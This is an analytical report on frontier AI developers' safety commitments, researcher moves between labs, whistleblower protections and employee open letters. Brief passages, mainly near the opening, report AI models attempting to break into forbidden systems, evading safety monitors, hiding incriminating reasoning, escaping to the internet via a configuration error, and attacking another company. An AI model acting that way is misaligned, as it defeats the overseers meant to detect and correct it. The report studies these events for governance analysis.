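When OpenAI released Astra, it reported a large improvement in behavior and one worrying change. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the previous model tried to break into forbidden systems 56 percent of the time when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and, when told to, can sometimes evade the monitors OpenAI depends on to catch misbehavior. OpenAI released the model anyway and promised to keep investigating.

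OpenAI had to stop again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and it paused training of its most capable models until October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Separating competition from everything else

There are too few companies to form a good comparison group. The developers that weakened their promises to pause all compete with each other, hire from the same pool of workers and answer to many of the same governments. Every frontier developer has serious competitors, so they can't be compared with one that doesn't.

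Possible causes also tend to occur at the same time. On February 24, Anthropic changed its policy, began using Mythos internally and received an ultimatum from the Pentagon. In the weeks around OpenAI's pause, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed security incidents, and American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

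The companies' explanations don't settle whether competition caused the changes. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically, but in its written statement it named the attack as one of two events that made the work more urgent. A company might prefer the first explanation because it suggests foresight, and both may be partly true.

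The Mythos and Astra cases contradict the claim that competition prevents a leading developer from holding back a model. Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for nine weeks, and OpenAI delayed Astra by at least a few weeks, while their competitors kept releasing models. Both companies were still among the leaders at the end of the year.

These short delays may not show how companies would handle longer ones. A few weeks cost both companies little compared with their sales, and both had selfish reasons to be careful, as Sacks argued. Neither had to give up its competitive position for months to protect strangers. Anthropic's old promise to pause mattered most in that situation, which is also where competition is most likely to decide what a company does.

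## Whether people who change employers carry safety practices with them

A developer's conduct depends on the people who run its safety tests and decide how to respond to the results. Many of them used to work for a competitor. They may bring careful habits with them, or they may move to companies where colleagues already think as they do.

### How many people move, and where they go

The best count of moves between employers comes from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Among those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). In November, DeepMind's chief strategy officer also joined Anthropic after about eight months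 in the job, IT之家 reported in *谷歌 DeepMind 核心高管再出走，首席战略官跳槽 Anthropic*.

Zeki also reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026.

These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies have 100 researchers each and both lose 5 in a year. If one doubles in size, it must hire 105 people, or 21 for each departure. If the other grows by 10 people, it must hire 15, or 3 for each departure. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022 and DeepMind's by 27 percent. Much of the gap between their ratios would therefore exist even if people left both companies at the same rate.

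The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to compare moves in both directions. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and the ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire attributes part of this to Anthropic being new and DeepMind having a larger, longer-serving staff. Despite these departures, DeepMind kept 78 percent of its recruits for at least two years, close to Anthropic's 80 percent. SignalFire (2026) gives no newer figures for moves between developers.

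None of these counts separates safety staff from other employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the few figures on safety staff when he told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. But this figure counts departures, and many of those who left did not join a competitor.

Safety researchers are also such a small group that little can be learned about them from overall staff flows. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety. He estimated some team sizes from published research and may have missed people inside the companies. But even if all 600 had worked at Zeki's ten companies, they would have been only about 3 percent of the staff Zeki tracked.

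### Why counts based on press reports disagree

Press reports name the people who move, so they could in principle show which of them worked on safety. However, counts of the moves differ widely. People used Keenable's tool, which searches the web and compiles reports automatically, to count moves between January 2025 and late August 2026. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) lists 14 moves, *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* (2026) lists 20, *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 and *frontier lab talent flows* (2026) lists 51. The report with 14 moves concludes that talent was flowing into OpenAI and Anthropic, while the one with 20 concludes that Meta gained the most.

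Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for what counts as a move. The scan with 41 moves started from about 150 press items, then removed duplicates, people who had founded companies, and moves to or from Microsoft. Keenable's *Talent flows out of Google DeepMind and OpenAI* (2026) includes founders and Microsoft and counts 56 moves. It required two sources for each move but still contains mistakes, such as listing Mustafa Suleyman as moving from DeepMind to Microsoft when he ran Inflection AI in between.

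All the scans also miss people who aren't famous. In *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, Nolan (2025) reports that Mira Murati had hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced Thinking Machines. One scan found the same number across the whole industry in twenty months.

The scans are more useful for timing. The scan with 41 moves shows 13 researchers joining Meta in June 2025, and the one with 20 also peaks that month. In 2026, more of the reported moves went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

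### What a move can change

Norm transfer happens when a company adopts a practice that new staff brought from a former employer. Sorting happens when people move to employers that already share their views, which doesn't necessarily change how anyone works.

The old employer can also lose an internal critic. An employee can see disappointing test results and argue against a release. Once they join a competitor, they no longer see the results, and their old managers can dismiss their criticism as self-interested.

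People who leave usually stay friends with former colleagues, and can ask them how a test works, warn them about a danger or recruit them. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) noted that one or two important hires can lead to more. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

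New hires from a competitor also know roughly how far along that company's next model is. Models of AI races differ on whether such knowledge makes a race safer. But unlike an embedded evaluator, someone who has left can't update this knowledge, so it will be out of date within months.

Staff moves probably matter more as companies publish less. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, and had made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. Safety research often exposes such weaknesses. If a company doesn't publish a test, its competitors may have to hire someone who has run it.

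### When sorting helps and when it does harm

Suppose two companies have 100 researchers each. At the first, 30 researchers prioritize safety, and at the second, 50 do. Then 15 of those 30 move to the second company.

| | First company | Second company | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| After | 15 of 85 (18%) | 65 of 115 (57%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

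The second company now looks much more careful, but nobody has changed their mind. If the 15 newcomers persuaded 10 of their new colleagues to put safety first, that would be norm transfer, and the total would rise to 90, or 45 percent.

Whether the move makes AI safer depends on what these researchers do for each company. Suppose they find dangerous flaws, and every ten of them halve the chance that a company misses one. The move then raises the first company's chance of missing a flaw from 12.5 percent to about 35 percent, and lowers the second's from about 3 percent to about 1 percent. If each company's model contains one dangerous flaw, the expected number of missed flaws rises from 0.16 to 0.36. The 15 researchers were far more useful at the first company because it had fewer people like them.

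But suppose managers ignore safety concerns unless most of their researchers share them. Before the move, neither company has a majority who put safety first. Afterwards the second company does, so the number of companies that act on safety concerns rises from zero to one.

The value of a safety researcher's move also depends heavily on which company is likely to build the most dangerous model. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center says he thinks Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for the average safety researcher to work. But DeepMind has plenty of talent and owns many computers, so it could well build the smartest models, while Anthropic rents its computers and might run into trouble if its suppliers became competitors. The more enjoyable job may therefore be the less useful one. I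 find this persuasive if DeepMind's managers listen to their safety staff, but much less so otherwise.

Sorting may already involve organisations other than the developers. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he studied the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character and constitution at Anthropic. Moves like this increase the number of safety-minded people inside the companies but reduce the number at outside organisations.

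Fast growth works against sorting. If a company's research staff grows by 152 percent in a year, at least three in five of them are new by the end of it. Many of Anthropic's recruits come from DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and they may bring those companies' habits with them. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's technical staff more aware of the dangers than their counterparts at other labs. But he has also recently met people at Anthropic who expect to muddle through because they think the company is better run than its competitors.

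### What changed when particular people moved

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they worried that it was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). Some of them had worked on a method of training AI systems from people's judgments of the systems' behavior, which Anthropic used for its own models.

However, this method had started to spread before the founders left. The 2017 paper that introduced it had authors at both OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind. OpenAI kept using the method after the founders left, and later trained ChatGPT with it. The method makes models more useful as well as better behaved, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it whoever they hired.

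Anthropic's founders did not bring a safety framework with them from OpenAI, because OpenAI did not have one in 2020. The idea for Anthropic's framework came later, from outside the company.

Leike's move in 2024 is a better example of work following a person. He had become OpenAI's head of alignment, and he resigned in May because he thought safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Later that month he joined Anthropic. According to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*, he planned to work on three subjects:

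- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI whose work is too complex for them to check directly;
- weak-to-strong generalization, or how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model without limiting it to the supervisor's own level;
- automated alignment research, or using AI to work on the problem of keeping AI under control.

Leike's team at OpenAI had worked on the same problems and had already published a paper on weak-to-strong generalization. Anthropic could have read that paper without hiring anyone, but hiring Leike gave it someone who could judge which ideas to try next and attract others to work on them. OpenAI dissolved his old team when he left, so Anthropic's gain was partly OpenAI's loss, and it is hard to say whether the total amount of this research went up or down. His move changed where the research happened, which is different from changing the rules for releasing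 a model.

Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy team. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on them or show signs of mental distress. She joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

This kind of knowledge could transfer well. Someone who has studied many difficult conversations knows which responses make things worse, and a published rule may leave most of that out. But I know of no change in Claude that Anthropic has credited to her. The company published its new constitution the month she arrived, too soon for her to have had much influence on it. Comparing how Claude answered distressed users before and after she joined would provide better evidence than her job title.

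### A safety hire from Anthropic to OpenAI

In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro moved in the less common direction, leaving a safety team at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, a job OpenAI had advertised at up to $555,000 a year (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). He took charge of preparing for severe risks. Altman promised to work with him on the changes needed "across our entire company", according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

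Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI should have been a good opportunity to spread safety practices, if senior staff can carry them to a competitor. But he had been at Anthropic for only about nine months, after almost three years as a product manager at DeepMind. Three weeks after OpenAI announced his appointment, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so he could hardly have used Anthropic's example to argue for a firmer promise at OpenAI.

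The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded his new team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff on other teams. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied disbanding the team but said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The two accounts mostly agree on who does the work, but not on whether those people still form a team. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) reported that Scandinaro would stay at OpenAI and concentrate on AI that can improve itself.

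OpenAI became more cautious that August, when it paused work on Astra and began rewriting its framework. Scandinaro may have contributed to this. But OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, which would have given any head of preparedness a strong argument for caution.

A newcomer also needs colleagues who stay long enough to learn safety practices, and OpenAI's safety staff had few of them. In early 2026 the company disbanded its mission alignment team and reassigned its seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three more departures that summer: the head of ethics, the former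 head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. Gizmodo also commented on the frequent turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders.

### Moves into Meta and Thinking Machines

Meta received far more researchers from OpenAI than Anthropic or OpenAI gained in any of these cases. One Keenable scan found 8 and another 14, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence group. A year after the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute judged that Meta had weakened or dropped its pledge to pause. If ordinary researchers carried safety rules with them, Meta's commitments should have become firmer. But Meta seems to have hired these people to build better models, and they had no obvious authority over its safety framework and may not have wanted any.

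Thinking Machines had people with more relevant experience. Lilian Weng had led safety work at OpenAI, and John Schulman had led alignment work there before spending half a year at Anthropic. The company was still not among the twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. It needed one less than a frontier developer did, because its only product was a tool for adapting other people's models.

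Its staff also moved again quickly. Three members of the founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, report that a former OpenAI researcher said the departures had more to do with money than anything else. They suggest that a shortage of chips and uncertainty about products may also have contributed. One of the three, Barret Zoph, left OpenAI again in June and had joined DeepMind by the end of August. His five months at OpenAI gave him little time to change how the company worked.

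Holden Karnofsky's case is the clearest link between a person and a written safety practice, though it does not involve a move between competing developers. Karnofsky had helped METR develop scaling policies and had the authority to rewrite Anthropic's. Most researchers who move lack that authority. He used it partly to remove the promise to pause, so knowing a practice well does not guarantee that someone will keep it unchanged.

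### Evidence from financial advisers

A handful of careers can't show how often practices spread. Researchers have better data on financial advisers in the United States, because regulators publish each adviser's employment history and any record of misconduct.

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied what happens when financial advisers get new colleagues through a merger. They used mergers because advisers do not choose these colleagues. Dishonest people might otherwise choose to work at the same firm, which would be hard to distinguish from colleagues influencing each other. The researchers compared branches of the same merged firm, which had the same senior management but received new colleagues with different misconduct records.

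Advisers were 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct if the merger brought them a colleague with a history of it. The researchers estimated that each case of misconduct leads to an average of 0.59 more cases through its effect on colleagues. The effect was stronger between people of similar backgrounds.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found sorting in the same industry. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to employ more offenders already. Some offenders therefore moved from strict firms to lenient ones, much as careful researchers move from the first company to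 the second in the sorting example.

Together, the two studies suggest that norm transfer and sorting can happen at the same time, and that people learn how to behave from their colleagues even when the firm's rules stay the same. This should apply to some behavior inside AI companies, such as how hard a team tries to make a model fail a safety test or whether anyone reports an awkward result.

I would not apply the 37 percent figure to AI developers. Misconduct can make an adviser richer, while careful testing usually slows a researcher's work, so bad habits may spread more easily than good ones. An adviser can also cheat a client alone, but the decision to delay a model belongs to executives, who answer to investors and watch their competitors. AI researchers also choose their new employers, whereas the merger study depended on advisers not having chosen their new colleagues.

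A similar study of AI developers would need a record of what each team did before and after a new colleague joined. When a large developer buys a smaller one, some teams get new colleagues and others don't, which might allow the same kind of comparison. But the companies would have to share internal data on testing, and there may be too few teams to give a clear answer.

### Non-compete clauses

The law affects how quickly people can take their practices to a competitor. A non-compete clause bars someone who leaves a company from joining a rival for a set time. California has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since the nineteenth century. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters there, so a researcher can leave one and start at another within days. The researcher may not take trade secrets but may use general skill and judgment in the new job.

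British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. London-based Google DeepMind has reportedly used clauses of six to twelve months for some of its AI researchers, who stay on their normal salary during that time. Those terms are generous, but a year is a long time in an industry that releases new models almost weekly.

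After a year's wait under a non-compete clause, what someone knows about a former employer's next model is nearly useless, because the model has probably come out. Knowing how to run a difficult test, or when to distrust a good result, stays useful for longer. Non-compete clauses may therefore only delay the spread of safety practices, while blocking most of what a company could learn about a rival's position.

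Noncompete clauses also slow down sorting. If DeepMind's safety researchers have to spend a year without work before joining Anthropic, more of them will presumably stay, which is what Xu would want. But managers may take their complaints less seriously, because they worry less about losing someone who can't easily leave. That weakens the pressure from recruits that the race to the top depends on. Those who leave anyway have to stop work until the clause expires. In the sorting example, 15 of the 80 researchers who put safety first would be idle for up to a year, a temporary loss of almost a fifth.

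The clauses have not stopped people from leaving DeepMind for competitors, since a quarter of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. However, Zeki's figures are global, and many of those people may have worked in California, where DeepMind cannot enforce a clause. Comparing DeepMind's safety staff in London and California would show much more about the clauses' effects. A developer that wants its competitors to copy its safety work could exempt its safety staff from the clauses, although many of them will know as much about its next model as its other employees do.

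## Whether employees acting across companies hold them to their commitments

Researchers who could quickly move to a competitor can put pressure on their employer without leaving. They can threaten to leave, complain in public, or sign letters with people who do the same job at other companies. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave it ("exit") or try to change it from inside ("voice").

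Managers take criticism more seriously when they know the critic could leave. But Hirschman noticed that criticism can also weaken when leaving is easy, because the people who care most about quality tend to go first. Loyalty, by which he meant attachment to the organisation, keeps some of those critics inside long enough to argue.

Leaving an organisation gives a person less protection when the organisation endangers everyone. Someone who gives up on a bad brand of car no longer has to drive one, but a researcher who leaves an AI developer still has to live with whatever it builds. That is a reason to stay and argue, or to leave and campaign from outside. Hirschman was wary of staying, citing American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but often kept their jobs in the hope of preventing something worse. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them.

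### What gives staff leverage and what takes it away

Staff might win concessions by threatening to leave. As a rough calculation, suppose a company loses $10 million whenever a researcher leaves, and refusing a request makes each of 100 researchers 20 percentage points more likely to leave. Refusing then costs the company $200 million on average, and it would readily delete a contract clause to avoid that.

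Delaying a model by a month would cost far more. Anthropic's expected sales in 2026 are about $4.4 billion a month. If a delay lost a tenth of that, it would cost $440 million, and about 220 researchers would have to make the same threat before giving in cost the company less than refusing. Every number here except the sales figure is invented, but on almost any plausible numbers, staff should find cheap concessions much easier to win than expensive ones.

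Developers pay researchers partly in shares that they earn over time. This reduces employees' leverage, because those who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet earned. Shares that employees already own and can sell have the opposite effect, since a rich employee can afford to resign. Confidentiality agreements also reduce leverage, because staff who have signed them often have to keep their public complaints vague.

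Employees in this industry are loyal to their companies partly because they believe the competitors are worse. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

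People leaving OpenAI used to risk losing their vested equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them ever to criticise the company. The clause also forbade them to reveal that it existed. The news site Vox reported the practice in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

OpenAI gave way within about a week. Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the clause. This is the clearest case of staff changing what a developer did. OpenAI reversed the practice its former employees had objected to, it was under no legal or competitive pressure to do so, and the only other obvious cause was the press coverage those employees had made possible. OpenAI also gave up very little by making the change.

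In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The signatories argued that current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable while governments did not, but that confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* emphasized the fear of retaliation.

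The signers wanted four things from every advanced AI company:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- a culture of open criticism;
- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Anthropic had a smaller version of OpenAI's problem. In July 2024, after an accusation on an online forum, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them and that people who had signed one were free to say so. The scandal at OpenAI very probably caused this, since the accusation was that Anthropic did the same thing. It is harder to say how much the letter contributed, because the letter came after OpenAI had backed down.

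### What the policies and laws now protect

That October, Anthropic wrote some of these protections into the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and could take a complaint about the officer to the board. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public, or from revealing that the clause existed.

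This meets most of the 2024 signers' requests on non-disparagement, but much less of their other requests. Reports go to Anthropic's own officer and board, not to an independent body. The usefulness of a procedure for reporting breaches also depends on how much the policy forbids. Under the old text, an employee could have reported the company for going ahead without the required safeguards. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause, so the same decision might no longer be a breach.

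OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in the same month. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only developer it graded that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Staff at other developers may have had similar protection, but outsiders, including prospective recruits, could not check.

California's Senate Bill 53 made part of this compulsory in January 2026. Frontier developers may not silence or punish covered employees who report, on reasonable grounds, a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and can recover legal fees if they win.

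The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be protected. It applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to posts on social media.

European law goes further in protecting employees who go public. From August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect someone who goes straight to the public if the danger is imminent or obvious. In Britain, where much of Google DeepMind works, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects. Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, because American law forbids listed companies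 from punishing employees who report securities fraud. A researcher who thinks Anthropic has misled investors about its risks may therefore have a better legal case than one who thinks only that the company is reckless.

Critics of the companies who work in the industry have often worried about conduct that breaks no rule. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading developers urged California's governor to sign a stricter bill, but he vetoed it.

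### Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic

Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on February 9, 2026. In a public letter he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and inside the organisation, to let values govern actions. He planned to return to Britain and study poetry.

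*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described Sharma's departure as one of several that week by people who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. If Sharma's departure put any pressure on the company, it was not enough to make Anthropic keep that promise.

But he made no demand that Anthropic could grant or refuse, and he did not accuse it of breaking a particular commitment. Managers who wanted to respond would have had to guess what he wanted. The new policy had also taken much longer than two weeks to prepare, so his resignation probably did not affect its contents.

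### Joint letters during the dispute with the Defense Department

The next letter, later that month, was much more specific. While the Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quotes another letter, in which workers urged Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reject the department's advances and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies.

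This was an attempt to keep a careful company from losing its business to a careless one. The department could replace Anthropic only if another developer agreed to the department's terms. Each company had less reason to give in if it expected the others to hold out, and employees could offer some evidence of whether they would.

The attempt failed in its main aim because OpenAI signed with the department anyway. When OpenAI reopened the agreement to add the clause on domestic surveillance, Altman wrote in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

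The new clause came closer to what the staff had asked for, and their pressure probably contributed to the change. But users and outside critics had also complained, and there is no public evidence that isolates the staff's influence. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned several days after the change, so her resignation cannot have caused it. She thought the company should have deliberated more about surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorization.

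On March 9 more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that they warned of damage to American competitiveness in AI. By then nearly 900 people had signed the joint letter. Anthropic won its injunction in California seventeen days after the brief. The main evidence against the government was its own statements, so the brief probably had a minor influence at most.

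Google's employees failed more clearly. About 600 of them, many from DeepMind, signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai opposing classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google signed its agreement anyway on April 27. The Decoder adds that Google, unlike OpenAI, agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

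Fortune (2026) contrasts this with 2018, when Google employees protested and several resigned over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. A successful protest at one company, like a unilateral commitment, doesn't stop competitors from doing what that company refuses to do. By April 2026 Google's competitors had already accepted the department's terms, so Google's managers could tell their staff that refusing would achieve nothing.

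### The July 2026 letter on pacing

On July 28, employees of the main American developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

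akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made that day, has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. The total later passed 1,300. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate, based on slightly later counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google. He also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Pressure from staff therefore seems weakest at some of the companies that outsiders consider least careful, as one would expect if safety-minded researchers have sorted themselves into a few employers.

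The signers included Dario Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. An open letter poses little threat to company leaders who have signed it themselves. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously.

The signatories also disagreed with each other. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan made in advance would be better than one made in a panic. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hoped the resulting rules would not be excessive. Others were much more alarmed, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

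Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants far stricter limits on AI, thought the wording was too soft. In his view, "emerging risks" could mean ordinary security problems or the end of humanity, depending on the reader. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. The ambiguity makes the number of signatures weaker evidence of what the signers would support in practice.

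OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost immediately. Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Altman said in a podcast the same day that developers might have to pace their work. The attack on Hugging Face explains OpenAI's pause that summer better than the letter does, because OpenAI had disclosed the attack a week before the letter and Altman had already said that some work was on hold. The attack probably explains some of the signatures too.

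The letter was addressed to the American government, which did not take it up in the following weeks. In early September the Trump administration instead won support from the Group of 20 countries for guidelines that favour light regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

The letter may also have changed what people in the industry expected of each other. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote beside his signature that it helped to establish "common knowledge" of the possible need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows of it and knows that the others do too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every lab saw that the rest also wanted to slow down. In the second two-company game above, a letter could change what both companies did if it raised,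 from 40 to 60 percent, the probability each assigned to the other being careful. But nobody measured the decision-makers' estimates, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported two days later that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

### The resignations of Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon

Coxon had signed the July letter. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined because he thought it was the more cautious of the two. He moved to safety work at Anthropic a week before he quit. On September 8 he announced that he was leaving the industry and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

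Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were locked in a race to get there first because they trusted no one else to. He urged other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions".

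He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its promises. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED the company was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and was not currently cutting corners. He feared that competition would eventually force it to. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not call the safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. He wanted the two companies to start by agreeing on limits for AI that improves itself.

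Coxon's resignation was more believable because he gave up shares by leaving. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised more harshly than Anthropic. Most researchers who resigned over safety before him did so after years in the job, when they presumably already owned their shares.

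Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August. He explained why on September 11, and wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more at that point. That is a rare effect with direct testimony behind it. He argued that competition leads every developer to invest too little in safety, and that one of them could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He asked for:

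- disclosure of how fast capabilities are growing and how close the companies are to AI that improves itself;
- stricter reporting of safety incidents and near-misses;
- safety frameworks that meet a minimum standard, with independent checks on whether companies follow them.

Benton went to METR to work on such checks. Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) quotes him as wanting to keep the public informed from outside. He keeps more of his influence than most employees who leave, because METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports. But METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, and an employee on the safety team may see much more.

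Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more worried they were. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit gave them an occasion for voice. Speaking out could also make them the kind of official dissenters he described, if the company gets used to senior staff predicting catastrophe and carries on as before.

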